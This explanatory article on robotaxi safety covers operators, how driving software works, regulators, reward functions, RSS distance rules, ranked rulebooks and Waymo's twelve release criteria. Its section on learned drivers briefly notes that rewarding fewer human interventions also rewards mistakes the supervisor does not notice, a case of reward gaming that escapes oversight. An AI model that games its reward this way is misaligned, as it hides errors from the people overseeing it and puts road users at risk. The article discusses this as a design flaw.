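# Robotaxi safety: how the goal of delivering passengers safely is specified and checked

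## Robotaxis and the goal of a safe trip

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. Passengers book one through a phone app. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying paying customers in Arizona in December 2018. By late 2026, several companies in the United States, China and the Gulf ran robotaxis as an everyday service.

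A robotaxi's goal is to deliver its passenger safely. A human taxi driver gets roughly that instruction and fills in the rest from experience. A robotaxi company has to write the rest down or train it into software, and then somebody has to check the result. Most disputes about robotaxis are about something this short statement of the goal leaves out.

### Who operates where

Waymo has the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in mid-November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In late October, UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* reported the company's claim of more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Waymo had already announced 500,000 in March, as Oh reported in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, so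 the public figure doesn't show how much ridership has grown since then. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives more detailed state data, with 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That would be around 70 percent of the company's rides if the weekly total were still about 500,000, and less if the total is now well above that.

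Waymo discloses little about the size of its fleets. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg estimate from September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The minimums for the ten largest local fleets add up to about 3,600 cars. Waymo reports 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. Tesla's safety report, as summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), counts 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, about two thirds of them in Austin. The report leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still carry a safety driver. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari's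 *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether that total includes supervised driving, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 3.1 million driverless miles.

Vehicle registrations are even less reliable. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Texas had 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on its register of driverless vehicles on 17 November, but warns that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Bloomberg estimated in September that there were only about 500 Waymos in the state's four service cities. The fleet may have grown by November, but probably not by that much.

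Zoox, which Amazon owns, competes with both. It first carried passengers in its purpose-built vehicle in Foster City, California, in February 2023. The available figures for China are about a year old. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's service, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run large programmes in cities such as Wuhan, Chongqing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. WeRide also works with Uber in Abu Dhabi, where their fleet had more than 100 cars by the end of 2025.

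### One ride, from booking to drop-off

The passenger enters a destination, and the company's dispatch software assigns an available car if the trip starts and ends inside the service area. That area's boundary is partly technical and partly political. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), a rider in Los Angeles in November 2026 could go to Torrance but not to the city's main airport, because Waymo was still negotiating with airport officials. The assigned car then drives empty to a pick-up point. Several of the 18 Chinese riders whom Deng and He interviewed complained that the cars stop at fixed places, which riders may have to walk to.

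Once the passenger is aboard, the ADS drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car and a delivery van has stopped in the bike lane.

- *Perception* turns the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds: one cyclist, one stationary van.
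- *Prediction* forecasts where each of them will be over the next several seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van.
- The *planner* chooses the car's next path and speed. Here it might slow the car and hold it behind the cyclist.
- *Control* converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The cycle repeats many times a second. Each module relies on the output of the previous one, so a fault early in the chain can look like a bad decision at the end. If perception misses a row of cones, the planner can follow its rules correctly and still send the car into a closed lane.

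Some companies have been replacing the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands, as Tesla did in 2024 with version 12 of its driving software. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this "end-to-end" design copes better with rare situations, because nobody can write a rule for every one of them. They also consider the modular design easier to debug, which matters for checking a robotaxi. An engineer can test a separate planner on its own, but an end-to-end network may not have one.

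When the software cannot resolve a scene, such as a junction half blocked by a road crew, it can send a question to remote assistance, a person elsewhere who gives advice but does not steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who answer specific requests and software that may use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, so they could not have watched every car continuously. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can get a stopped car to move.

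Remote assistance can be hard to distinguish from driving. According to TechYes (2026), Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff occasionally drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, while Waymo's can prompt a car to move forward at 2 mph without controlling it directly. Every company in the inquiry claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office, which ran the inquiry, doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car. If the office is right to doubt it, remote agents are part of the safety system, and any test of the software alone is incomplete.

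At the destination, the planner has to find somewhere to stop, which can be the hardest decision of the trip on a busy street. Fleet operations staff then take charge of the car. They charge, clean and repair it, retrieve it if necessary, and may work for another company. In Nashville, the ride-hailing firm Lyft does this work for Waymo and earns a fee for each car that is available to leave the depot, as Sriram reported in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.

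### Level 4 and its limits

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within stated conditions and handles its own failures there, so the car needs no one at the wheel. Level 5 would remove those conditions. The main robotaxi services are at Level 4. The level describes who is responsible for driving but doesn't measure how well the car is driven, so a car that crashed often could still be Level 4.

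The stated conditions form the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the ADS is designed to drive. A company sets its own ODD and usually widens it in steps, though a regulator may cut it back. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless cars to use the state's roads, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other freeway markets too. An ODD written as a list of road types has an obvious weakness, because a road can change overnight while its type stays the same, as when two lanes of a freeway are closed for repaving.

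When the car leaves its ODD, or something breaks, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a trip that it cannot or should not continue. In the SAE scheme, this can mean pulling off the road or stopping in the current lane. How far the risk can be reduced depends on what the car can still do. Stopping in the lane may be sensible on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a freeway, and in front of a fire station it endangers people who never come near the car. If a person has to retrieve or drive the car to end the stop, it counts as an immobilisation, which California's new rules require companies to report.

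### What "safely" leaves unsaid

A robotaxi passenger wants to arrive uninjured. That goal includes getting out in a safe place and knowing what to do in an emergency, which Deng and He found riders were unsure about.

People outside the car also have a claim to safety, and they never agreed to the ride. Their interests usually match the passenger's, since a crash is bad for everybody, but the two can conflict. Deng and He cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which robotaxi users preferred software that puts the passenger's safety first. A regulator could hardly adopt that preference, because the study did not sample pedestrians.

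A robotaxi can also break traffic law without hurting anyone, and a count of crashes would miss those violations. For example, federal officials have been looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid, and none of the reported episodes involved a collision or an injury. Enforcement is also difficult because police have no driver to ticket. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes one solution, a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" that officers issue to the company.

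Police officers and road crews can override the ordinary rules with a raised hand or a line of cones. Human drivers learn to read these signals, but robotaxis have had trouble with them. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California now lets local emergency officials send companies an electronic boundary around an incident, which does not depend on the car recognizing signals on the road. The companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, and must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

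Finally, robotaxis share the street with other users. A robotaxi stopped across a junction is about as safe as a car can be for its passenger, but it may be holding up a bus or an ambulance. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and drivers in San Diego County complain that its cars fill public charging stations. It is debatable whether these effects count as "safety", but they belong somewhere in the goal because the public would soon stop accepting a fleet that ignored them.

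### Three questions that get confused

Robotaxi safety involves three separate questions: what the system should do, whether it does it, and who decides whether that is enough. People often offer an answer to one of these as an answer to another.

In the freeway dispute, for example, everyone agrees that the cars should stay out of closed lanes, but it takes evidence to establish whether they do. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. In earlier disputes Waymo has cited its crash record, which by its own analysis shows 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. The DMV nevertheless found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's analysis and the DMV's finding can both be accurate, because the crash record is an average over a great many mostly uneventful miles, while the DMV was judging a particular behaviour that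 earlier fixes had failed to stop. Waymo says that the Route 101 incident involved no collision, so it would not appear in the crash record.

The question of who decides how much safety is enough has no technical answer. Vehicle standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that someone has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Before the California DMV grants a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define the phrase. The company makes the judgement first, when it releases its software, and the outcome then depends on which agency has the power to challenge that judgement.

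### The agencies, and what a recall is

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate their use on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal vehicle standards, collects crash reports, investigates defects and can force a recall. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA does not approve them before they go on sale. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and incidents, often in depth, and recommends changes but cannot order them. In California, a company needs a DMV permit to put driverless cars on the road and a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry passengers in them. The DMV has stronger safety powers than the CPUC. It requires testing with a safety driver and then without one, at least 50,000 miles at each stage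 for ordinary cars, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use). It can also suspend a permit or limit a fleet's size, location, speed and the weather it operates in. The mileage requirement mainly screens out systems that are plainly unready. American drivers travel tens of millions of miles for each death, so 50,000 miles without incident provide almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

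A recall begins when a manufacturer concludes, sometimes under pressure from an investigation, that its vehicles have a safety defect. The manufacturer files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the planned fix, which it must provide free of charge. For a robotaxi, the fix is often a software update that the company can send to its own fleet without bringing the cars to a workshop. NHTSA does not test the update first, though it can reopen the matter if the defect persists. A completed recall therefore shows that every affected car has the fix, but whether the fix works only becomes clear on the road. Waymo filed a recall report in June 2026 over more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, and it resumed freeway service later that year, before the Route 101 incursion.

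## Writing the driving goal into software: rewards, safe distances and ranked rules

Engineers have to give the planner a way to compare possible paths. Researchers have published three main approaches. Engineers can score each path by adding up points for everything that matters, require the car to keep a distance from which it can always stop, or rank the rules so that the more important one applies when two conflict. A working system may combine them.

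### Adding up points

The simplest approach gives each path a single number. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, researchers call this number a reward, and the software learns to maximise it. Conventional planners often minimise a cost instead, which is the same idea with the sign reversed. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort the usual reward terms into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. The designer chooses a weight for each term and adds the weighted terms together.

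The weights determine how much of one goal the car gives up for another. If a minute of delay loses 60 points and a hard brake loses 20, the car scores higher by braking hard twice to save a minute. That may be fine, but collisions are scored on the same scale, so a large enough time saving would also outweigh a given chance of hitting somebody, and the designer may never have worked out how large that saving is.

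Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked for problems of this kind in research on reinforcement learning for driving from leading journals and conferences. Their paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, sets out eight sanity checks for reward functions. One is to work out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally, if a trip can end only at the destination or in a crash. Below that rate, driving scores higher.

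A crash penalty can look severe and still be too small. Suppose, for illustration, that completing a 10 km trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 100 and staying parked earns nothing. If *p* is the probability of a crash on a trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 10(1 − *p*) = 100*p*, which gives *p* = 1/11. Software that maximizes this score would therefore choose to drive even if it crashed nearly once every 110 km. To lower the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million points.

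Knox and colleagues report flaws in nearly all the reward functions they examined, which came from research papers and not from robotaxis in service. The finding therefore doesn't show what crash rate any commercial planner would accept. It does suggest that a reward function can pass peer review while implying preferences its designers would reject if they saw them spelled out.

Raising the crash penalty to a million points makes driving score worse than parking until the software crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000. Software early in training crashes far more often than that, so it scores best by standing still. Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise reward functions for not taking context into account. A balance between speed and caution that suits an empty road at night is unlikely to suit the road outside a school.

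### A minimum distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they sought a safety guarantee that did not depend on weights. They argued that road testing could not provide one. Showing by mileage alone that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

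Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first of these becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. To avoid a collision, it must have started at least this far back:

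d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂)

- d is the minimum distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b₁ is the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve after the response time.
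- b₂ is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The first two terms after the zero give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The next term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving forward as it stops. The maximum with zero rules out a negative distance.

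In one example, a car follows another, both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- Before braking, the rear car covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 m.
- It is then moving at 16 m/s and needs 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.06 m.

The minimum distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m. If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must brake at b₁ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. The proof that this works is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes too short, the required braking leads to either another safe gap or a full stop, without contact. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so it covers a drive of any length. *Slow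 Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of this proof in KeYmaera X, software for checking proofs about systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion.

The proof depends on its assumptions about the two cars, and b₂ is an assumption about how hard someone else's car can brake. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum distance is 28.5 m, and a robotaxi following at 25.7 m could hit it. An engineer could avoid this risk by assuming that every car ahead might stop instantly, which removes the last term and gives 39.75 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption, and they want regulators to set the assumed values.

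The robotaxi's own braking is uncertain too, because road grip varies. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² in the example, it needs 36.4 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to ensure safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. Braking values that are safe on ice would leave a huge gap on a dry road, and other drivers would fill it.

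### What the distance rule leaves out

The formula above only covers two cars going the same way in one lane. RSS has separate definitions for sideways movement, oncoming cars, junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view, and these also rely on assumptions about reasonable behaviour. For example, RSS lets a car drive as if a pedestrian waiting at a red signal will stay on the sidewalk and one hidden behind a parked car won't dart into its path. If the pedestrian at the red signal steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

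That may be a fair way to assign blame, but a car that is never at fault can still crash often. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect. Drivers behind keep running into it, so it could have twice the total crash rate of a human driver without being at fault in any of the crashes. RSS helps prevent this because it also limits how hard the front car may brake. But the limit only helps if the human driver behind keeps the distance the formula requires, and many won't.

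RSS also covers only collisions, so it can be only one part of a robotaxi's goal. It leaves comfort and progress to a separate reward function, and its following-distance rule doesn't stop a robotaxi from entering a closed lane that has no cars in it or parking across the exit of a fire station. Despite these limits, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses RSS as a starting point.

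### Ranking instead of weighing

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. The measure matters most when the car can't comply. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

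A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. A gain on a lower-ranked rule therefore cannot make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

Suppose a robotaxi on a freeway comes up behind slow traffic, and the lane to its right is empty because a road crew has closed it with cones. The planner can stay behind the traffic or enter the closed lane. Its designer has set a penalty of one point for each second of delay and 50 points for entering a closed lane.

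| | Brake and join the queue | Enter the coned-off lane |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0 |
| Closed lane | 0 | 50 |
| Delay | 90 | 10 |
| Weighted total | 90 | 60 |

The weighted planner chooses the lower total and drives into the work zone. If the designer raised the penalty to 100 points, the car would brake, but it would still drive through the cones to avoid a three-minute delay in a queue. If delays can grow without limit, a long enough delay will outweigh any finite penalty.

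Now suppose the designer ranks the rules, with collisions first, closed lanes second and delay last. The options tie on collisions and braking does better on closed lanes, so the car brakes. It would brake even if the queue were an hour long. Waymo's recall over the priority its software gave to freeway hazards suggests that the order matters in practice too.

### What ranking costs

A ranking can produce a bad result when every option breaks some rule. Censi and colleagues ran a planning experiment in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car cannot stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane because that path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook put avoiding at-fault collisions ahead of avoiding other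 collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed, which reduced the company's liability but made the crash worse.

It isn't obvious who should rank the rules. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and regard nearly every other priority as open for discussion. They think national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the rules on safety and liability after public debate. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs that might conflict. They propose grouping the rules into about a dozen levels, which makes this manageable, but someone still has to assign each rule to a level.

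The right order of the rules can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. *ScenicRules* adjusts the ranking by swapping groups of rules until the results agree better with human judgements of sample trajectories. This is sensible, but the ranking then partly depends on who made the judgements and which trajectories they saw.

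Uncertainty is a more serious problem. The original rulebook compares outcomes, but a planner has to choose before the outcome is certain. In the example of the queue and the cones, the planner might estimate a two-in-a-million chance of a collision in the queue and a one-in-a-million chance in the empty closed lane. Because collisions rank first, a strict ranking would send the car through the cones, even though the difference is probably smaller than the error in the estimates.

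Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number. It might be the average violation, the worst possible one or the average over, say, the worst 5 percent of cases. The planner then counts only the excess:

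excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If the designer accepts a collision risk of up to five in a million, both options score zero on collisions, so the choice depends on the closed-lane rule, and the car brakes.

Perception needs a threshold too. A car may detect two cones near the edge of a lane and calculate a 5 percent chance that the lane is closed. With no threshold, avoiding even this small chance outranks avoiding any delay, so a stray cone could keep the car out of an open lane indefinitely. With a threshold of 10 percent, the car would use the lane. But if the road crew has closed the lane and the 5 percent estimate is wrong, the car will drive into the work zone without breaking any of its rules.

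A threshold brings back some of the judgement that ranking seemed to avoid, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. I think this is still an improvement on weights, since a regulator can debate a risk of "five in a million" more easily than a weight of 50 points. Some conflicts remain hard, such as Wongpiromsarn's example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with traffic may both raise the risk of a crash, so ranking safety above the law doesn't by itself determine how fast the car should go.

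Finding the exact best policy under these rules is generally infeasible with limited computing time, as Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*. The paper offers an algorithm that can stop early and report how far its answer might be from the best. The guarantee on that gap assumes a known limit on how sharply each risk can change between similar policies. The driving test was a simulated highway merge.

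### Goals inside a learned driver

Someone has to write the goal down when using rewards, distance rules or rulebooks, but an end-to-end model gets much of its goal from examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two-stage training in which the model first imitates competent human drivers and then improves through reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

In the imitation stage, the model is trained to do what the human driver did. It learns habits that nobody would think to write down, such as how to merge politely, but it also learns the drivers' faults. If most of them drive a little over the speed limit, a good imitator will too, even though no engineer decided that it should. Because competent drivers seldom get into serious trouble, the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

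The second stage needs a reward, so it can run into the difficulties that Knox and colleagues found. Nebot and Berrio Perez mention rewards for wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Rewarding fewer interventions also rewards mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic that this stage can make a model safer than a human driver, but they list reward design and the realism of the simulations among the obstacles.

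*DriveSafer* (2026) says that catastrophic failures still limit the practical use of end-to-end models. Its method adds explicit safety terms during training and safety guidance when the model chooses a path. On NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving software, this reduced catastrophic failures, meaning scenarios with a score of zero, by 48 percent. That is a large gain from stating part of the goal explicitly again, but just over half of the failures remain. The system's overall score was 90.3 despite these failures, so a good average can hide the worst cases. Its designers have not yet tried it on a real car.

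*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public work in the field improves benchmark results but offers no formal guarantee. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need a separate mechanism that monitors or limits the learned planner while the car drives. RSS and traffic rules could both serve as such limits. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the scene and removes any manoeuvre that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone.

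This kind of check needs explicit data. The distance formula requires the position and speed of the car in front, and enforcing a lane closure requires information that the lane is closed. An end-to-end network may not produce this data in a usable form, in which case the company needs a second perception system to supply it. If both systems were trained on similar data, they may well miss the same cones marking a closed lane.

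### Objectives that nobody outside can read

Robotaxi operators do not publish their planners' objectives, so the public does not know what weights, thresholds or rankings Waymo, Tesla or Zoox use, or how far their planners rely on them, if at all. Even Censi and colleagues, whose account is unusually open, state in a footnote that their examples illustrate the philosophy and are not the precise specification in nuTonomy's cars.

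Companies have understandable reasons to keep a planner's objective private, since it is valuable to competitors and might be awkward to defend in court. But outsiders then cannot calculate the crash rate that a robotaxi's planner would accept, or look up whether it ranks staying out of a closed lane above avoiding a long delay. If the planner is learned, even the company might have to run tests to find out.

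## Waymo's safety case and its twelve criteria for release

People at a robotaxi company have to decide when a version of the software is fit to carry passengers, whatever objective its planner has. Waymo has published more about this decision than about its planner. Papers from 2023 and 2025 describe the procedure in some detail but leave out the thresholds for passing.

### Where "absence of unreasonable risk" comes from

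Waymo's overall test for a release is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase that comes from both law and engineering. US federal law defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury. NHTSA can therefore act against a dangerous defect even in a car that meets every federal standard.

Engineers take the phrase from ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles that defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sensibly allows for some risk, since no trip is free of it. But it sets no numerical limit, and engineers have no standard reference for society's moral concepts.

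### Three standards for one closed lane

Suppose a robotaxi drives into a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that each of the main standards deals with a different part of the problem.

ISO 26262 covers faults, so it applies if the car missed the cones because a sensor failed or a programmer made a mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, the car's exposure to situations where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm. The ratings determine how much protection the hazard needs. The last rating, "controllability", fits robotaxis badly because nobody is at the wheel.

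ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while every part works as designed. For example, nobody may have specified what the car should do when cones run diagonally across a lane, or its cameras may be unable to pick out the cones in heavy rain. Developers search for such circumstances and reduce the risk until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen doubt that a company can finish this search before launch. If there are a great many kinds of hazard, each very rare, some will remain undiscovered however long the company looks.

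UL 4600 covers the whole system and requires a safety case. It includes long lists of topics to consider, encourages adding up the total risk, and counts harm to people, animals and property. It also requires the company to keep measuring safety after launch. But the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow UL 4600 and settle on different levels.

### Waymo's 2023 framework

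Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, sort hazards into three classes:

- *Architectural* hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- *Behavioural* hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- *In-service operational* hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

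A hazard in one class may have a remedy in another. For example, Waymo could deal with a blind spot by moving a sensor or by making the car drive more slowly. A hazard leads to harm only if somebody is exposed to it and neither the car nor anyone else brings the situation under control, so Waymo can intervene and take measurements at several points. Counting close passes can reveal a problem earlier than counting crashes, before anyone gets hurt.

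For each hazard class, Waymo needs acceptance criteria, which describe what an acceptable risk would be, and validation targets, which are the values the system has to reach. "Crashes no more often than comparable human drivers" could be a criterion, and a particular crash rate would be its target. To look for gaps in its criteria for driving behaviour, Waymo places each one along five dimensions:

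- *Severity potential* is how badly an event could hurt people. One scale it uses runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for a maximal one.
- *Conflict role* is whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one.
- *Behavioural capability* is obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions.
- *Functionality status* is whether the system is fully working or degraded.
- *Level of aggregation* is whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates.

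Conflict role is different from legal fault, so a robotaxi can start a conflict without being to blame for the crash.

Excluding severity, the dimensions give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover one of them, the overall rate at which a fully working car avoids collisions in conflicts that somebody else starts. Other methods have to cover the rest.

In the safety case, Waymo claims that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. The people who write the case must also record the limitations of each argument and the alternatives they rejected, because a safety case can easily turn into a collection of favourable evidence. They work separately from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. Even so, Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument doesn't mean the driving system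 is good.

### The twelve criteria

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the twelve criteria for that review.

| Criterion | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
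| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with every cause above the risk target | Likelihood and worst plausible severity of each cause; share of analyses complete |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Risk from attacks on the car or service | Difficulty of each attack and its likely consequences |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements | A test for each requirement; a risk review of those without a pass |
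| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Response to conflicts that other road users start | Results for groups of scenarios, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity | Real and simulated crashes and near misses, compared with a human benchmark and earlier releases |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Rates and durations, delays to others, retrievals, effect on crash risk |
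| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Scenario tests; violations per mile or per encounter; review of sample events |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Notable events from all the criteria; analysis of clusters |
| 9. High severity | Behaviour in situations that could cause serious injury | Coverage of known situations; rate of discovery of new ones; predicted outcomes |
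| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible consequences of software bugs | Bugs from road driving and simulation, their causes, and whether staff have resolved them |
| 11. Risk management | Risk from missing or inadequate requirements | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour; number of open issues and delays in closing them |
| 12. Field safety | New risks that appear in service | Continuous monitoring; regular reviews of the monitoring programme |

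Several of these criteria, including system safety and risk management, cover whether staff have finished the analyses and closed the issues on time, as well as how the car drives. This is useful because a dangerous situation may never have come up in testing, but it also means that part of the evidence for a release shows how diligently staff worked.

Criterion 5 relies heavily on simulation. For example, when a safety driver takes over during a test, Waymo can simulate what the car would have done without the intervention. The predicted crash rate can include crashes that happened only in simulation, and its accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated cars and pedestrians behave.

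Criterion 6 distinguishes between a stop, from which the car recovers, and a stranding, after which someone has to retrieve it. It matters to people outside the car because a stopped or stranded car can block traffic. A release could in principle do badly on this criterion even if its cars never hit anything.

### Who signs off

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on every release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff examines the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the board as a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

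The committee and board weigh the twelve results together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo can't yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion has formal priority over the others. A single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past.

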